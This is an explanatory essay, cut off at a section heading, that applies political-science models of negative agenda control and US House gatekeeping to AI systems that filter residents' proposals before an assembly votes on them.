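# Negative agenda control: how an AI that screens out proposals can steer decisions

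## What gatekeeping is in a legislature and in an AI system

Negative agenda control is the power to stop a proposal from reaching a vote, and political scientists call anyone who holds it a gatekeeper. They developed the idea mainly for legislatures, where committee chairs and party leaders decide which bills the full chamber considers. An AI system can also be a gatekeeper. Quack AI's product documentation, *Proposal Processing & AI Filtering*, describes software agents that screen proposals before the members of an online organisation vote. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies that includes helping to set the agenda.

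Suppose a city lets residents propose changes to its bylaws, and an assembly of residents votes on them. In one year, 1,000 proposals arrive. An AI system reads them all and sends 500 to the assembly, whose members debate freely, vote in secret and count the votes honestly. What power does the AI have over the city's bylaws?

The AI cannot get anything adopted, since a bylaw changes only when a majority wants the change. It can influence decisions only through the 500 proposals it held back. If the assembly would have voted down all of them, the AI saved the members some reading without changing any outcome. If the assembly would have adopted 40, then 40 bylaws that a majority would have changed stay in force, and no ballot records this. Each of those 40 is a missed approval, meaning a withheld proposal that the members would have adopted had they seen it. If most of the 40 would have loosened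 the rules on landlords, while proposals to tighten those rules reached the assembly, the year's decisions lean towards tighter rules even though there was nothing wrong with any single vote.

### Blocking, proposing and ordering

A proposal is a change that somebody asks a group to adopt. The voting body is the group of people who make the final choice, such as a legislature, a grant panel or a citizens' assembly. The status quo is whatever stays in force if the voting body adopts nothing, such as the existing law or last year's budget.

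Many models of voting place policies on a single left-to-right scale and assume that each member prefers policies closer to his or her own favourite. The median member is the one with half the other members on each side. Her favourite policy wins any majority vote, because she and everyone on the opposite side of her from a rival policy will vote against the rival. If members can amend a proposal once it arrives, which is called an open rule, the body should therefore end up at the median member's favourite whatever the original text was.

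Positive agenda control is the power to get one's own proposal put to a vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a paper on online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, reviews earlier research on company shareholders. It reports that proposals sponsored by management pass at very high rates, and that management wins more than its share of close votes. Part of that success may come from managers holding back proposals they expect to lose. Still, whoever writes the options can pick the version they prefer among those a majority will accept.

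Someone who controls the order of votes can steer the outcome without blocking or writing any proposal. Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, recalls a result from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, that virtually any alternative can beat any other with the right manipulation of the agenda. For example, three members might rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A chair who wants C holds the vote between A and B first, then puts the winner, A, against C. A chair who wants A starts with B against C, then puts the winner, B, against A.

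A gatekeeper with only negative agenda control can do none of this. It can only withhold proposals that others wrote, without changing them. If the question is yes-or-no, withholding the proposal leaves the status quo in place. If the body is choosing among several options, it must choose from those the gatekeeper lets through.

### A right to block and the power it gives

In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel distinguish gatekeeping rights from gatekeeping power. Someone has a gatekeeping right if the rules allow them to decline to act and so leave the status quo in place. They have gatekeeping power if using that right leads to an outcome they prefer to the one that would otherwise have followed.

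Suppose a city limits new buildings to 30 metres. The median member of its assembly prefers a limit of 60, and the chair, who decides whether the subject comes up at all, prefers 40. If she lets it come up under an open rule, the assembly will set the limit at 60, which is 20 metres from her preference. If she blocks it, the limit stays at 30, only 10 metres away. She therefore blocks it, and she has gatekeeping power. If the existing limit were 10 metres, blocking would leave it 30 metres from her preference and opening the subject would leave it only 20 away, so she would open it. She would have the same right to block, but it would gain her nothing. The right is useful to her only when the existing limit is between 20 and 60 metres, a range called the blockout zone in models of agenda control.

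A veto is the power to reject what the voting body has already chosen. The timing matters because the body can choose something that the veto holder will accept. If the chair in the example of the 30-metre limit had a veto instead of control of the agenda, the assembly would know that she would reject 60 and would offer 49. She would accept, because 49 is 9 metres from her favourite and the status quo is 10 metres from it. The median member would also be much better off with 49 than with 30. In the formal models that Crombez and colleagues study, a veto likewise Pareto-dominates a gatekeeping right with the same holder, meaning that somebody gains from the veto and nobody loses. An AI filter, meaning an AI system that decides which of other people's proposals reach the voting body, acts before the members have chosen anything, so they get no chance to offer a compromise such as 49.

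If gatekeeping rights are so wasteful, a group that writes its own rules has little apparent reason to grant them. Crombez and colleagues surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that written gatekeeping rights are rare or non-existent, although political scientists routinely build them into their models. This is a real objection to treating a committee chair as having an absolute right to say no. But an office may still have gatekeeping power without such a right, because overruling it takes more trouble than most people will go to.

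### How a bill dies in the US House

In the US House of Representatives, several offices can each stop a bill without defeating it in a vote of the full chamber. After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker, who leads the chamber, refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the chair, always a member of the majority party, essentially picks which ones the committee will try to act on. Most referred bills get no hearing. A bill can formally advance without one, but the committee normally has to vote to report it, which means sending it to the full House with a recommendation. The chair normally chooses which text the committee considers reporting.

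A reported bill goes on a calendar, which is a list of bills eligible for debate. Many never come up. The majority party's leaders largely decide which do, mainly in two ways. They can schedule a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can ask the Rules Committee for a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for that one bill. The House must adopt the rule before it takes up the bill. Majority members outnumber minority members on the Rules Committee by nine to four, and the Congressional Research Service describes the committee as generally an arm of the majority leadership.

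Brooklyn Law School's *Federal Legislative History Research*, a guide to legal sources, reports that under 3% of the bills introduced in any Congress become law and that most never get past the committee stage. The figure shows how crowded the process is. Gatekeeping doesn't account for all of the remaining bills, since plenty of them would have lost on the floor or duplicated others. Only a bill that the House would have passed counts as a missed approval.

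### Why Cox and McCubbins speak of a cartel

The best-known theory of who uses these gates, and for what, comes from the American political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins. Their *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) describes the majority party as a "legislative cartel" whose members jointly seize the power to make the rules of legislation, which in theory belongs to the whole House, and use it to stack the process in their own favour. Like firms in a cartel, party members profit from a common agreement but each has a reason to cheat on it, so the party's leaders police the deals. Cox and McCubbins also pointed out that much of the advantage requires no daily effort, because a party can draw up the committees' jurisdictions, assign the members and then let things run on "automatic pilot". An AI filter works in much the same way, since somebody sets its criteria once and it then applies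 them to every proposal that arrives.

Cox and McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House decides which existing policies are open to change, even if every bill that reaches the floor ends at the policy the median member prefers. They were replying to sceptics who had a strong argument that American parties hardly mattered. Party leaders could seldom force members to vote against their own views or their constituents', so each decision should land at the median with or without parties. The reply accepts nearly all of this, but it still requires some party discipline, because the majority must win the procedural votes that keep it in control of the agenda.

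They also argued that the majority's ability to push its own bills grows as its members come to agree with one another, but that its ability to block bills is unconditional. A divided majority has as much power to block as a united one, and may value it more, since keeping a divisive subject off the floor is one of the few things its factions can agree on. *Modeling Agenda Power* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005), a chapter of the same book, quotes Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker in 2003, who gave as one of his principles "to please the majority of the majority". Hastert added that a Speaker's job did not include speeding up bills that most of his own party opposed, even where a majority of the House might favour them.

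### Safe issues

The idea that power can lie in what never comes up for decision is older than cartel theory. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz set it out in 1962 in "Two Faces of Power", which criticised the treatment of power in Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?*, published a year earlier (Stone 2006). Dahl had looked for power by studying who prevailed in actual decisions, and Bachrach and Baratz thought this left out half the subject. In a follow-up paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they called the missing half "nondecision-making", meaning the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values and myths as well as its institutions and procedures.

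Agenda control is only a small part of this. A grievance that nobody dares to write down never reaches a gatekeeper, so a count of withheld proposals won't include it. But the 1962 article bears directly on AI because Bachrach and Baratz attribute power to whoever raises barriers to the public airing of conflicts, "consciously or unconsciously" (quoted in an online course from FutureLearn). On that view, a gatekeeper doesn't need a plan, and we can ask how a filter affects decisions without first settling whether it intends anything.

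Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 paper defines power more strictly, as a relationship that requires a conflict of interests or values, a party who gives way, and a threatened penalty that this party knows about and fears. An AI filter that works unseen fits this definition less well because it threatens nobody. The nearest of their terms is manipulation, which they class with force because it leaves its target no choice about what to do. The difference is partly one of wording, since "power" here means only the ability to change what a body decides. But the stricter definition also reflects a real difference in how people can respond. A member of Congress who knows that a chair is holding up her bill can bargain or complain to the newspapers, while a member of the city's assembly cannot object to the loss of a proposal she has never heard of.

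### When an AI filter resembles a legislative gatekeeper

The legislative theory applies to an AI filter only if four conditions hold. The most basic is that other people write the proposals. An AI that drafts options, or rewrites them before they reach the voting body, also has positive agenda control, so a theory of blocking will understate its influence.

The filter must also be able to stop a proposal. Software that comments on each of 1,000 submissions and passes them all on may well sway the members, but it acts only as an adviser, whose comments they can disregard. Ranking is a borderline case, because a low rank is only advice when members read the whole list, but the ranking blocks the last 800 proposals if members run out of time after number 200.

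When the filter blocks a proposal, there has to be a definite outcome to compare with what would have happened otherwise. In the House, the existing law continues, and it can be compared with what the members would have replaced it with. On a grant panel, the money a rejected applicant doesn't receive usually goes to another applicant, so the comparison is between those two applicants. If a withheld proposal might return next month or perhaps never, there is no fixed outcome to compare.

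The remaining condition is that the voting body cannot easily bypass the filter. Scholars disagree about whether this holds in the House, where members can in principle appeal against a committee's inaction and pull a bill onto the floor by a series of votes. Some infer that a determined majority always gets its vote, so committees block only what the majority is content to lose. Cox and McCubbins call this "remote majoritarian" reasoning and reject it as a description of the real House because such appeals usually take too much time and effort, an assumption they state openly. An AI filter's rules may let any member open a folder of every withheld proposal. But a member who wants to rescue one has to know it exists, and reading 500 proposals is the work the filter was meant to spare them. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a survey of how online organisations make decisions, recommends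 judging access to the agenda by both the formal rule about who may propose and the practical path from discussion to a binding vote, a test that also suits an AI filter.

All four conditions share a difficulty. Gatekeeping power, as Crombez and colleagues define it, means getting an outcome that the gatekeeper prefers, and it is unclear whether an AI system prefers anything about height limits. But blocking can steer policy whether or not the system has preferences, as long as proposals that would move policy one way get through more often than equally popular proposals that would move it the other way. This pattern might come from the system's training, from the instructions of whoever installed it, or from an accident of wording that the system treats as a sign of low quality. No single rejection has to matter much. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*,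 observes that algorithmic decisions with modest individual effects can amount to significant power when they are concentrated enough, and gives the example of a platform that promotes or demotes individual posts. A single AI filter may apply one set of leanings to every proposal a city receives, whereas gatekeeping in the House is divided among many chairs and leaders who do not always want the same thing.

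The comparison between a legislature and an AI system is an argument, not an established result. Cox and McCubbins wrote about elected politicians, and no study appears to have tested their theory on an AI system. Writers on AI use the same vocabulary, but sometimes with a different meaning. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), a workbook, attributes "agenda-setting power" to the people and organisations who decide whether to build a system at all. The argument also borrows only part of the theory. Cox and McCubbins explain at length why a party holds together, including the roles of its senior partners, the temptation to cheat and the need to win the next election, and none of that has a counterpart in a single piece of software. Their account of how blocking affects policy once somebody can block proposals might still apply.

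## The cartel agenda model and how blocking bills moves outcomes

In the height-limit example, the chair blocked a bill because she preferred the existing limit to the one the assembly would have chosen. The cartel agenda model of Cox and McCubbins applies the same comparison to every issue a legislature could take up, so we can calculate how far blocking moves policy as a whole.

The model uses three points on a left-to-right line. F is the favourite policy of the median member of the whole body, which American political scientists call the floor. G is the gatekeeper's favourite policy, and q is the status quo on a particular issue. The model assumes that everyone dislikes two policies equally if they are the same distance from their favourite, whether to the left or the right, and that everyone knows everyone else's favourite.

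The gatekeeper moves first. If it opens the gate, the outcome under an open rule is F; otherwise, q stays in force. So the gatekeeper is choosing between F and q, whatever the bill's author wrote, and it blocks the bill whenever q is closer to G than F is.

Suppose G lies to the right of F. The policies that the gatekeeper prefers to F lie between F and the point equally far from G on the other side. That point is 2G − F, so the blockout zone runs from F to 2G − F. The formula also works when G lies to the left. With F at 60 metres and G at 40, the far end is 80 − 60 = 20, which gives the range from 20 to 60 metres in the earlier example. In *Party and Policy in Lineland*, Aldrich, Cox and colleagues give the same formula and note that the zone disappears when F and G coincide, because the gatekeeper then wants exactly what the body would choose.

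For the US House, G is the favourite of the majority party's median member. The model treats dozens of committee chairs and party leaders as one gatekeeper, which is a large simplification. Cox and McCubbins defend it by arguing that all these office-holders observe a minimal duty to their party, similar to the principle Speaker Hastert described.

### A worked example

Suppose F is 0, G is 0.3, and the status quos on 1,000 separate issues are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The blockout zone runs from 0 to 2 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.6. It covers 0.6 units of a line that is 2 units long, so the gatekeeper blocks 30% of the issues, or 300.

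| Status quo | Share of issues | Gate | Average outcome | Gatekeeper's average distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | open | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 30% | shut | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 20% | open | 0 | 0.30 |
| All issues | 100% | | 0.09 | 0.255 |

On the 700 issues that reach the members, the outcome is 0, which is 0.30 from the gatekeeper's favourite, G. The 300 blocked policies stay where they were, between 0 and 0.6. They average 0.30, and their distances from G range from 0 to 0.30, with an average of 0.15. Over all 1,000 issues, the average outcome is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, and the average distance from G is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.255. Without a gate, the average outcome would have been 0 and the average distance from G would have been 0.30.

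The whole shift comes from the blocked votes, because every vote that was held ended at the median member's favourite policy. Each of the 300 blocked issues is a missed approval, since a majority prefers 0 to any policy in the zone. This is why Cox and McCubbins, in their reply to the sceptics, treat Congress as holding a series of votes on different issues instead of a single vote.

The gatekeeper gains less from blocking than the median member loses. On average, policy ends up 0.045 closer to the gatekeeper but 0.09 further from the median member. Both effects grow with the distance between the two. With status quos spread this way, the shift in the average outcome equals the square of the distance between F and G, as long as the zone stays inside the range of existing policies. A gatekeeper at 0.1 would shift the average by only 0.01, while one at 0.5 would shift it by 0.25. The shift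 grows this quickly because moving the gatekeeper further out both widens the zone and leaves the blocked policies further from the median. A gatekeeper who nearly agrees with the body can therefore do little to bias decisions by blocking in its own interest.

A random filter can leave the median member worse off than a biased one. If a filter withholds 300 of the 1,000 issues at random, it protects as many left-wing policies as right-wing ones, so the average outcome stays at about 0. But policy ends up 0.15 away from the median member on average, compared with 0.09 under the self-interested gatekeeper, because some of the policies that survive by chance are extreme.

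### The floor agenda model and rolls

Cox and McCubbins contrast this with a "floor agenda" model, in which nobody can block anything and every status quo moves to F. Wiseman and Wright (2008), in *The Legislative Median and Partisan Policy*, compare the two models. Their predictions differ only for policies that start inside the blockout zone. A policy that starts at −0.8 or 0.9 ends at 0 in both models, so its movement is not evidence of whether the majority party can block bills.

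The difference appears in rolls, which are bills that pass against the votes of most members of a party. If the status quo is at 0.4 and a bill would move it to 0, each member votes for whichever is closer, so the dividing line is halfway, at 0.2. The majority party's median member, at 0.3, votes no, along with all the party members to her right and any between 0.2 and 0.3. Together they are most of the party. The bill still passes because everyone to the left of 0.2 votes for it, including the median member of the whole body.

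In the floor agenda model this happens on every issue with a status quo between 0 and 0.6, so the majority party has a roll rate of 30%. In the cartel model its roll rate is zero, because it blocks the bills that would roll it. Wiseman and Wright use this difference as a test. If the majority can block bills, its roll rate should stay at zero however far its median member is from the floor median, but if it can't, its roll rate should fall as the two medians move closer together. The test becomes weaker as the gap shrinks, since both models predict no rolls when F and G are the same.

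The minority party's roll rate is easier to misread. If its median member is at −0.5, she prefers any status quo between −1 and 0 to a new policy at 0, so most of her party votes against change on those 500 issues and loses in both models. That is 500 of 1,000 passed bills (50%) in the floor agenda model and 500 of 700 (71%) in the cartel model. The minority's roll rate rises by 21 percentage points because fewer bills pass in total, although the number passed against its wishes stays the same. The share of passed bills that move policy to the right, the majority's side, also rises from 50% to 71%. Someone who looked only at the bills that passed might conclude that the majority had been pushing its own programme, when it had only blocked 300 bills that would have moved policy left.

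A majority roll rate of exactly zero is an idealisation. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Agenda Control*, Cox and McCubbins point out that it assumes the majority can control the agenda at no cost. If a president from the other party campaigns for a bill, for example, the House majority may come under intense public pressure over it. A few rolls therefore don't refute the theory, but the theory has to explain when they should occur. Otherwise, no number of rolls would count against it.

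Blocking also makes influence harder to find in the voting record. *Vote buying and negative agenda control* (Van Parys, 2026) offers this as an explanation for why researchers find only limited effects of money on how American politicians vote. In the paper's formal model, an interest group may win over the relevant legislators so completely that the vote never takes place. A researcher who compares donations with recorded votes would then miss the cases in which the money had the most effect.

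Outcomes that lean towards a gatekeeper are weak evidence of gatekeeping until we know where the body's own members stand. Wiseman and Wright used estimates of House members' left-right positions to track the chamber and its parties from 1857 to 2000. On average, the chamber's median member was three times as far from the minority party's median as from the majority's. So even if every policy ended up at F, policy would still favour the majority, because the elections that gave it more seats had also moved F towards it. Likewise, a city whose bylaws match the leanings of its AI filter may just have an assembly that shares them.

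### A gatekeeper who looks ahead

The gatekeeper in the model judges a bill by what it will become after the members amend it. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay examined this foresight in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983), which compares "sincere" with "sophisticated" behaviour. A sincere gatekeeper, who judges each bill by its text, will block different bills from a sophisticated one, who foresees the amendments.

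With F still at 0 and G at 0.3, suppose the status quo is 0.1 and somebody submits a bill at 0.3, exactly what the gatekeeper wants. If the gatekeeper judges the bill only by its text and lets it through, the members amend it to 0, which is further from 0.3 than the status quo was. A gatekeeper who anticipates the amendment blocks the bill, and policy stays at 0.1.

A gatekeeper can also make the opposite mistake and block a bill that would have led to a better outcome for it. Suppose the status quo is 0.8 and the bill is at −0.3. The bill as written is 0.6 from the gatekeeper's position, while the status quo is 0.5 away, so a gatekeeper who judges the text blocks it. A gatekeeper who looks ahead lets it through, knowing that the members will amend it to 0, which is only 0.3 away.

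The first of these mistakes can make a gate useless. If every author wrote bills at 0.3, a gatekeeper who judged only the text would open the gate every time, and policy would always end up at 0, as it would without a gate.

An AI filter that scores each submission only on its text works like the gatekeeper who doesn't look ahead, unless its designers built it to predict what the members would do with the proposal. It can still change outcomes under an open rule, but its scores are a poor guide to the direction of the change. In the example with the status quo at 0.8, a filter that gives high scores to moderately right-wing policies rejects a left-wing text and so preserves a policy well to the right of any it would score highly.

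In this example, a gatekeeper that looks ahead can gain from blocking even if it has only a rough idea of what the majority wants. Suppose it wrongly believes that F is 0.1. It will block changes to status quos between 0.1 and 0.5 and allow changes to those from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.6. The changes it allows are the ones it would gain least from blocking, so it still gets 0.040 of the 0.045 it would have gained with perfect knowledge.

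Predicting what will happen once a bill is let through is much harder when a decision has more than one dimension, as when a bylaw sets both a height limit and a required number of parking spaces. In such cases there is usually no policy that beats every other. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, illustrate the danger with a legislature of three members, one of whom acts as the committee that decides whether bills reach the floor. The committee and one colleague prefer a bill to the status quo, so the committee lets it through. But that colleague and the third member both prefer an amendment to the bill. The amendment beats the bill and then the status quo, leaving the committee worse off than if it had blocked the bill.

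Shepsle and Weingast, who credit Denzau and Mackay with identifying this risk, conclude that a committee able to act only at the start has essentially only the power to block. They trace committees' wider influence to a second chance at the end of the process, when committee members negotiate the final text with the other chamber and can refuse to agree. A gatekeeper without that second chance may have reason to block even bills it likes. In that case, the one-dimensional model would understate how much a cautious gatekeeper blocks.

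### When members cannot amend

Many bodies vote yes or no on a fixed text. The House does this under a closed rule, and a city does much the same when it puts residents' proposals on a ballot. The gatekeeper now has to compare the status quo with the bill as written. If the members would reject the bill, blocking it doesn't change the outcome. If they would pass it, the gatekeeper should block it whenever the status quo is closer to G than the bill is.

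There is no longer one blockout zone for all bills, because the gatekeeper's choice depends on the text of each bill. If the status quo is 0.5 and the bill is at 0.3, the gatekeeper blocks it under an open rule, since the members would amend it to 0. Under a closed rule, it lets the bill through and gets its favourite policy, because the median member also prefers 0.3 to 0.5. If the status quo is 0.7 and the bill is at −0.2, the gatekeeper's decisions are reversed. It lets the bill through under an open rule, since the members would amend it to 0, but blocks it under a closed rule, since policy would move all the way to −0.2.

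A ban on amendments also makes the gatekeeper more powerful when several people submit proposals on the same subject. Suppose the status quo is −0.4 and residents have sent in versions at −0.1, 0 and 0.35. A gatekeeper at 0.3 can withhold the first two and send only the version at 0.35, which a majority will accept because it is slightly closer to 0 than the status quo is. Policy then ends up close to the gatekeeper's position, even though the gatekeeper wrote none of the proposals. The more submissions there are, the more likely it is that one will suit the gatekeeper this well.

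Someone who can write proposals as well as block them doesn't have to wait for a suitable one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gave political science its standard model of such a "setter", who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the status quo is −0.2, the median member will accept anything up to 0.2 on the other side, so a setter whose favourite is 0.3 offers 0.2. If the status quo is −0.5, she will accept anything up to 0.5, so the setter offers 0.3. The worse the status quo is for the median member, the more she will concede to escape it. The setter can improve on the status quo unless it lies between 0 and 0.3. Over all 1,000 issues, the average outcome is 0.255, and the setter's average distance from its favourite is 0.045. Blocking alone brought the gatekeeper 0.045 closer to its favourite, while writing the offers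 as well brings the setter 0.255 closer, more than five times as much.

The majority party in the House can sometimes become a setter by bringing a bill to the floor under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. Aldrich, Cox and colleagues combine this power with the power to block bills. In their model, party leaders block a bill when most of the party prefers the status quo to F, and offer a bill under a closed rule when most of the party prefers some other policy to both. But a majority of the House has to adopt the closed rule first. Majority-party members who are close to F would do better to vote the rule down and amend the bill, so the party needs some way to keep their votes.

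### Who loses inside the majority party

Plain blocking raises the same problem, since it hurts some members of the party that does it. Jenkins and Monroe (2012), in *Buying Negative Agenda Control in the U.S. House*, found that majority-party members in the 30% of the blockout zone closest to the floor median are worse off if only policy is counted.

The worked example shows why. One moderate member of the majority party has a favourite policy of 0.1. If the 300 blocked issues had gone to a vote, policy on each would have ended up at 0, only 0.1 away from her. Blocking them leaves policy scattered between 0 and 0.6, about 0.22 away from her on average. A colleague at 0.5 is also about 0.22 away on average, but he would have been 0.5 away without the blocking, so he gains a great deal.

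For a member at a point x in the zone, the average distance from the blocked policies is (x² + (0.6 − x)²) / 1.2. Without blocking, policy would move to F and the distance would be x. The two distances are equal when x is about 0.176, which is 29% of the way across the zone and matches Jenkins and Monroe's figure. Members between 0 and 0.176 lose from the blocking. Members at 0.6 and beyond gain the most, because policy on blocked issues is on average 0.3 closer to them than F would be, twice the gain of the party's median member.

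In a body that decides by majority vote, the moderates could end this by joining the minority party to bring blocked bills to a vote, so their own party has to give them a reason not to. One way is to trade across issues. Aldrich and colleagues report a result from Cox and McCubbins about what happens if the majority party sets policy at its own median on a whole bundle of issues. If the members line up in the same order on every issue, they cannot all gain, because the same moderates lose each time. But a member who is moderate on taxes and has strong views on farming may gain enough on farming to accept her loss on taxes.

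The other solution is to pay them. In an article for Good Authority, Jenkins and Monroe describe how they tested this using the campaign contributions that majority-party leaders made to their own members over four Congresses, beginning in 2001. Centrists who lost out on policy received significantly more than other members of the party, and those who lost more received more. Leaders can offer other benefits too, but contributions are among the few that researchers can count.

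The link between the size of the loss and the size of the payment fits the side-payment explanation well, but it doesn't quite prove that the leaders were buying consent. Centrists often hold competitive seats, which leaders have reason to fund whether or not they need help with the agenda, and the members closest to the other party may also have the hardest elections.

The theory also explains what keeps a gatekeeper in place, which the basic model leaves out. If a majority can remove a gatekeeper, it lasts only while enough of the people it hurts get something in return, or while removing it is too much trouble. An assembly could also vote to switch off an AI filter, but the filter saves its members reading. Everyone gets that benefit, including members whose favourite proposals it blocks, so the filter may last without members getting anything else in return.

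### What blocking cannot do

The power to block proposals doesn't help a gatekeeper when the status quo is worse for it than F, as with the chair and the 10-metre limit. If the status quo is −0.9, the gatekeeper would prefer 0.3, but the best it can do is open the gate and accept 0. If the status quo is 1, it also opens the gate, and policy moves past 0.3 to 0.

How much the gate helps the gatekeeper therefore depends heavily on where existing policies are, even if the gatekeeper, the members and the rules stay the same. If all 1,000 status quos lay between −1 and 0, the gatekeeper would open the gate on every issue, and its power to block would make no difference. If they were all spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, it would block everything, and the average outcome would be 0.3, exactly its favourite.

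What counts as the status quo also depends on how the law is written. If a housing subsidy continues until the assembly repeals it, a gatekeeper who supports the subsidy can protect it by blocking repeal. If the subsidy expires every year unless the assembly renews it, a gatekeeper who opposes it can end it by blocking renewal. So a gatekeeper can bring about a large change by doing nothing, if that change happens by default.

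Over time, blocking has the most effect when the body's views change. After one round of decisions in the worked example, 700 policies are at 0 and 300 are still between 0 and 0.6. Nothing else will move as long as nobody's views change. Suppose new members then arrive and F shifts to −0.4, while the gatekeeper stays at 0.3. The blockout zone now runs from −0.4 to 1, which includes every existing policy, so the gatekeeper blocks every proposal. The average policy remains at 0.09, although the new median member would move all 1,000 to −0.4. Most of the policies the gatekeeper now protects are the 700 at 0, which it let through in the first round even though it prefers 0.3.

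In the House, elections limit how long this can last. Wiseman and Wright found that the chamber median varied far more than the party medians, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over the whole period against 0.09 for each party. But the largest swings in the chamber tended to come when control changed hands, and the new majority then also gained the power to block bills. An AI filter stays in place when the members change. If a city chooses a new assembly by lot every year but never revises the filter's criteria, and those criteria favour some policies over others, the filter could keep protecting decisions that suited an earlier assembly long after the residents stopped wanting them.

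## Evidence that gatekeeping changes what legislatures pass

If the majority party in the US House blocks bills it opposes, it should rarely be "rolled", meaning that few bills should pass against its wishes. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2023), a study mainly of state legislatures, reports that the majority party was rolled on fewer than 0.5% of final passage votes in Congress between 2013 and 2021. Cox and McCubbins found a similar pattern in House votes going back to 1877, which *Unpacking Agenda Control in Congress* (Carson, Monroe and Robinson 2009) sums up by calling the majority party "almost never rolled".

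Parties outside the majority lose much more often. *Agenda power in the Italian chamber of deputies, 1988-2000* reports that opposition parties had an average roll rate of about 20% on final passage votes, while the governing parties' rate was close to zero.

Cox and McCubbins argue that the House majority party rarely loses votes because its leaders block the ones they expect to lose by not scheduling them.

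They also classed each bill that reached a House final passage vote between 1877 and 1998 as moving policy left or right, according to whether left-leaning or right-leaning members tended to support it. From the mid-1890s on, over 80% of the bills that reached final passage in a typical Congress moved policy towards the majority party's median, according to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science. In the worked example above, with the majority's median member at 0.3, the share was 71%. Moving her out to 0.375 would raise it to 80%.

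Thomas Reed, the Republican Speaker of the US House, rewrote its rules in 1890. Until then the minority could frustrate the majority with delaying tactics. Reed had said in 1880 that "the best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch". The House later dropped his rules, then re-adopted them in 1894. The share of bills moving policy towards the majority rose abruptly when the rules came in and stayed high, a pattern that is hard to explain by a slow change in members' opinions.

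But Reed's rules also made it easier for the majority to pass its own bills, and that alone would raise the share of bills that move policy towards the majority. Suppose that in each Congress 200 bills move policy towards the majority and 100 move it away, a share of 67%. If new rules increase the 200 to 400, the share rises to 80%, even though the majority blocks no more bills than before. The same doubt applies to an example from the House's tax committee in *Final Passage Votes* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005). Republicans held the majority in the Congress of 2003 and 2004, and they sponsored 61 of the 64 bills that the committee reported. Democrats sponsored the other three, and the two of those that passed the House both concerned relations with Burma. The chair may have blocked many popular Democratic bills, or he may just have spent the committee's time on Republican ones.

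Cox and Katz (2003), in *Gerrymandering Roll-Calls*, did not use roll rates. They took methods for measuring whether an electoral system favours one party, applied them to House votes from 1879 to 2000, and found a systematic bias towards the majority party. The bias was strongest from 1889 to 1910, when critics called the Speakers "czars", and from 1961 to 2000, after the House had enlarged the Rules Committee to weaken the conservatives who had been holding up bills there. These results suggest that the majority's advantage depends on who controls the agenda and that it has varied a good deal. That variation is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the power to block is unconditional.

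### Why there might be few rolls without a gate

Keith Krehbiel, the best-known sceptic about party power in Congress, has pressed that last point. If the majority party has the same power to block in every Congress, that power can't explain why the roll rate is higher in some Congresses than in others. Something else must vary, and it may also explain the low average without the power to block. Cox and McCubbins answer that the drawbacks of using the power vary, but this explanation works only if researchers can measure those drawbacks separately from the rolls.

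How easily a party can be rolled depends partly on its size. Suppose the majority party has 240 of the 435 seats in the House and the minority has 195. A bill needs 218 votes if everyone is present. It rolls the majority if it passes even though most of that party, at least 121 members, votes no. At most 119 majority members can then vote yes, so at least 99 votes must come from the minority, which is more than half of that party. The majority is therefore rolled only when most of the minority votes yes along with enough majority members to reach 218. Rolling the minority is much easier, since the majority can supply all 218 votes by itself. The larger the majority party, the more of its members must break with it before it can be rolled.

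Preferences can also keep the roll rate low. In the worked example without a gate, moving the majority's median member from 0.3 to 0.02 would cut the majority's roll rate from 30% to 2%.

Krehbiel (2007), in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature*, built a fuller model of this kind. Members in the model belong to parties but vote according to their own preferences, with some random variation and no party influence. Krehbiel concluded that people who infer party influence from roll rates overstate it, and that they exaggerate the majority's influence relative to the minority's. Data from the House were consistent with the model. Both theories therefore predict a low majority roll rate and a high minority one, and the gap between the two rates isn't enough to choose between the theories.

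Patterson and Schwartz (2020), in *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, worked out how to count all the possible ways a roll could occur. They report that the House's observed roll rates are approximately what chance would produce, either alone or under several natural constraints. If so, parties aren't needed to explain the rates that Cox and McCubbins found. This match doesn't rule out blocking, though, because members of Congress do not vote at random and two very different processes can produce the same average.

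Patterson and Schwartz also argue that a roll isn't always a failure of agenda control, since the majority's leaders may cause one on purpose. In January 2013, for example, the House passed a deal to avoid sudden tax rises and spending cuts, although the Republican majority voted against it by 151 to 85. Republican leaders had scheduled the vote. A party may want a bill like this to pass, so that voters don't blame it for the consequences of failure, and still prefer most of its members to be on record against it. Roll rates can therefore mislead in both directions, because a party that blocks nothing may have a low rate and a party in full control of the agenda may choose to have a few rolls.

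A low roll rate can be evidence of party influence, but only after allowing for the majority's baseline risk of being rolled. *When Do Low Roll Rates Indicate Party Influence?* (Richman 2020) estimates counterfactual roll rates to compare the rolls that happened with those that would have happened without a gate.

### Members who are equally far from the centre

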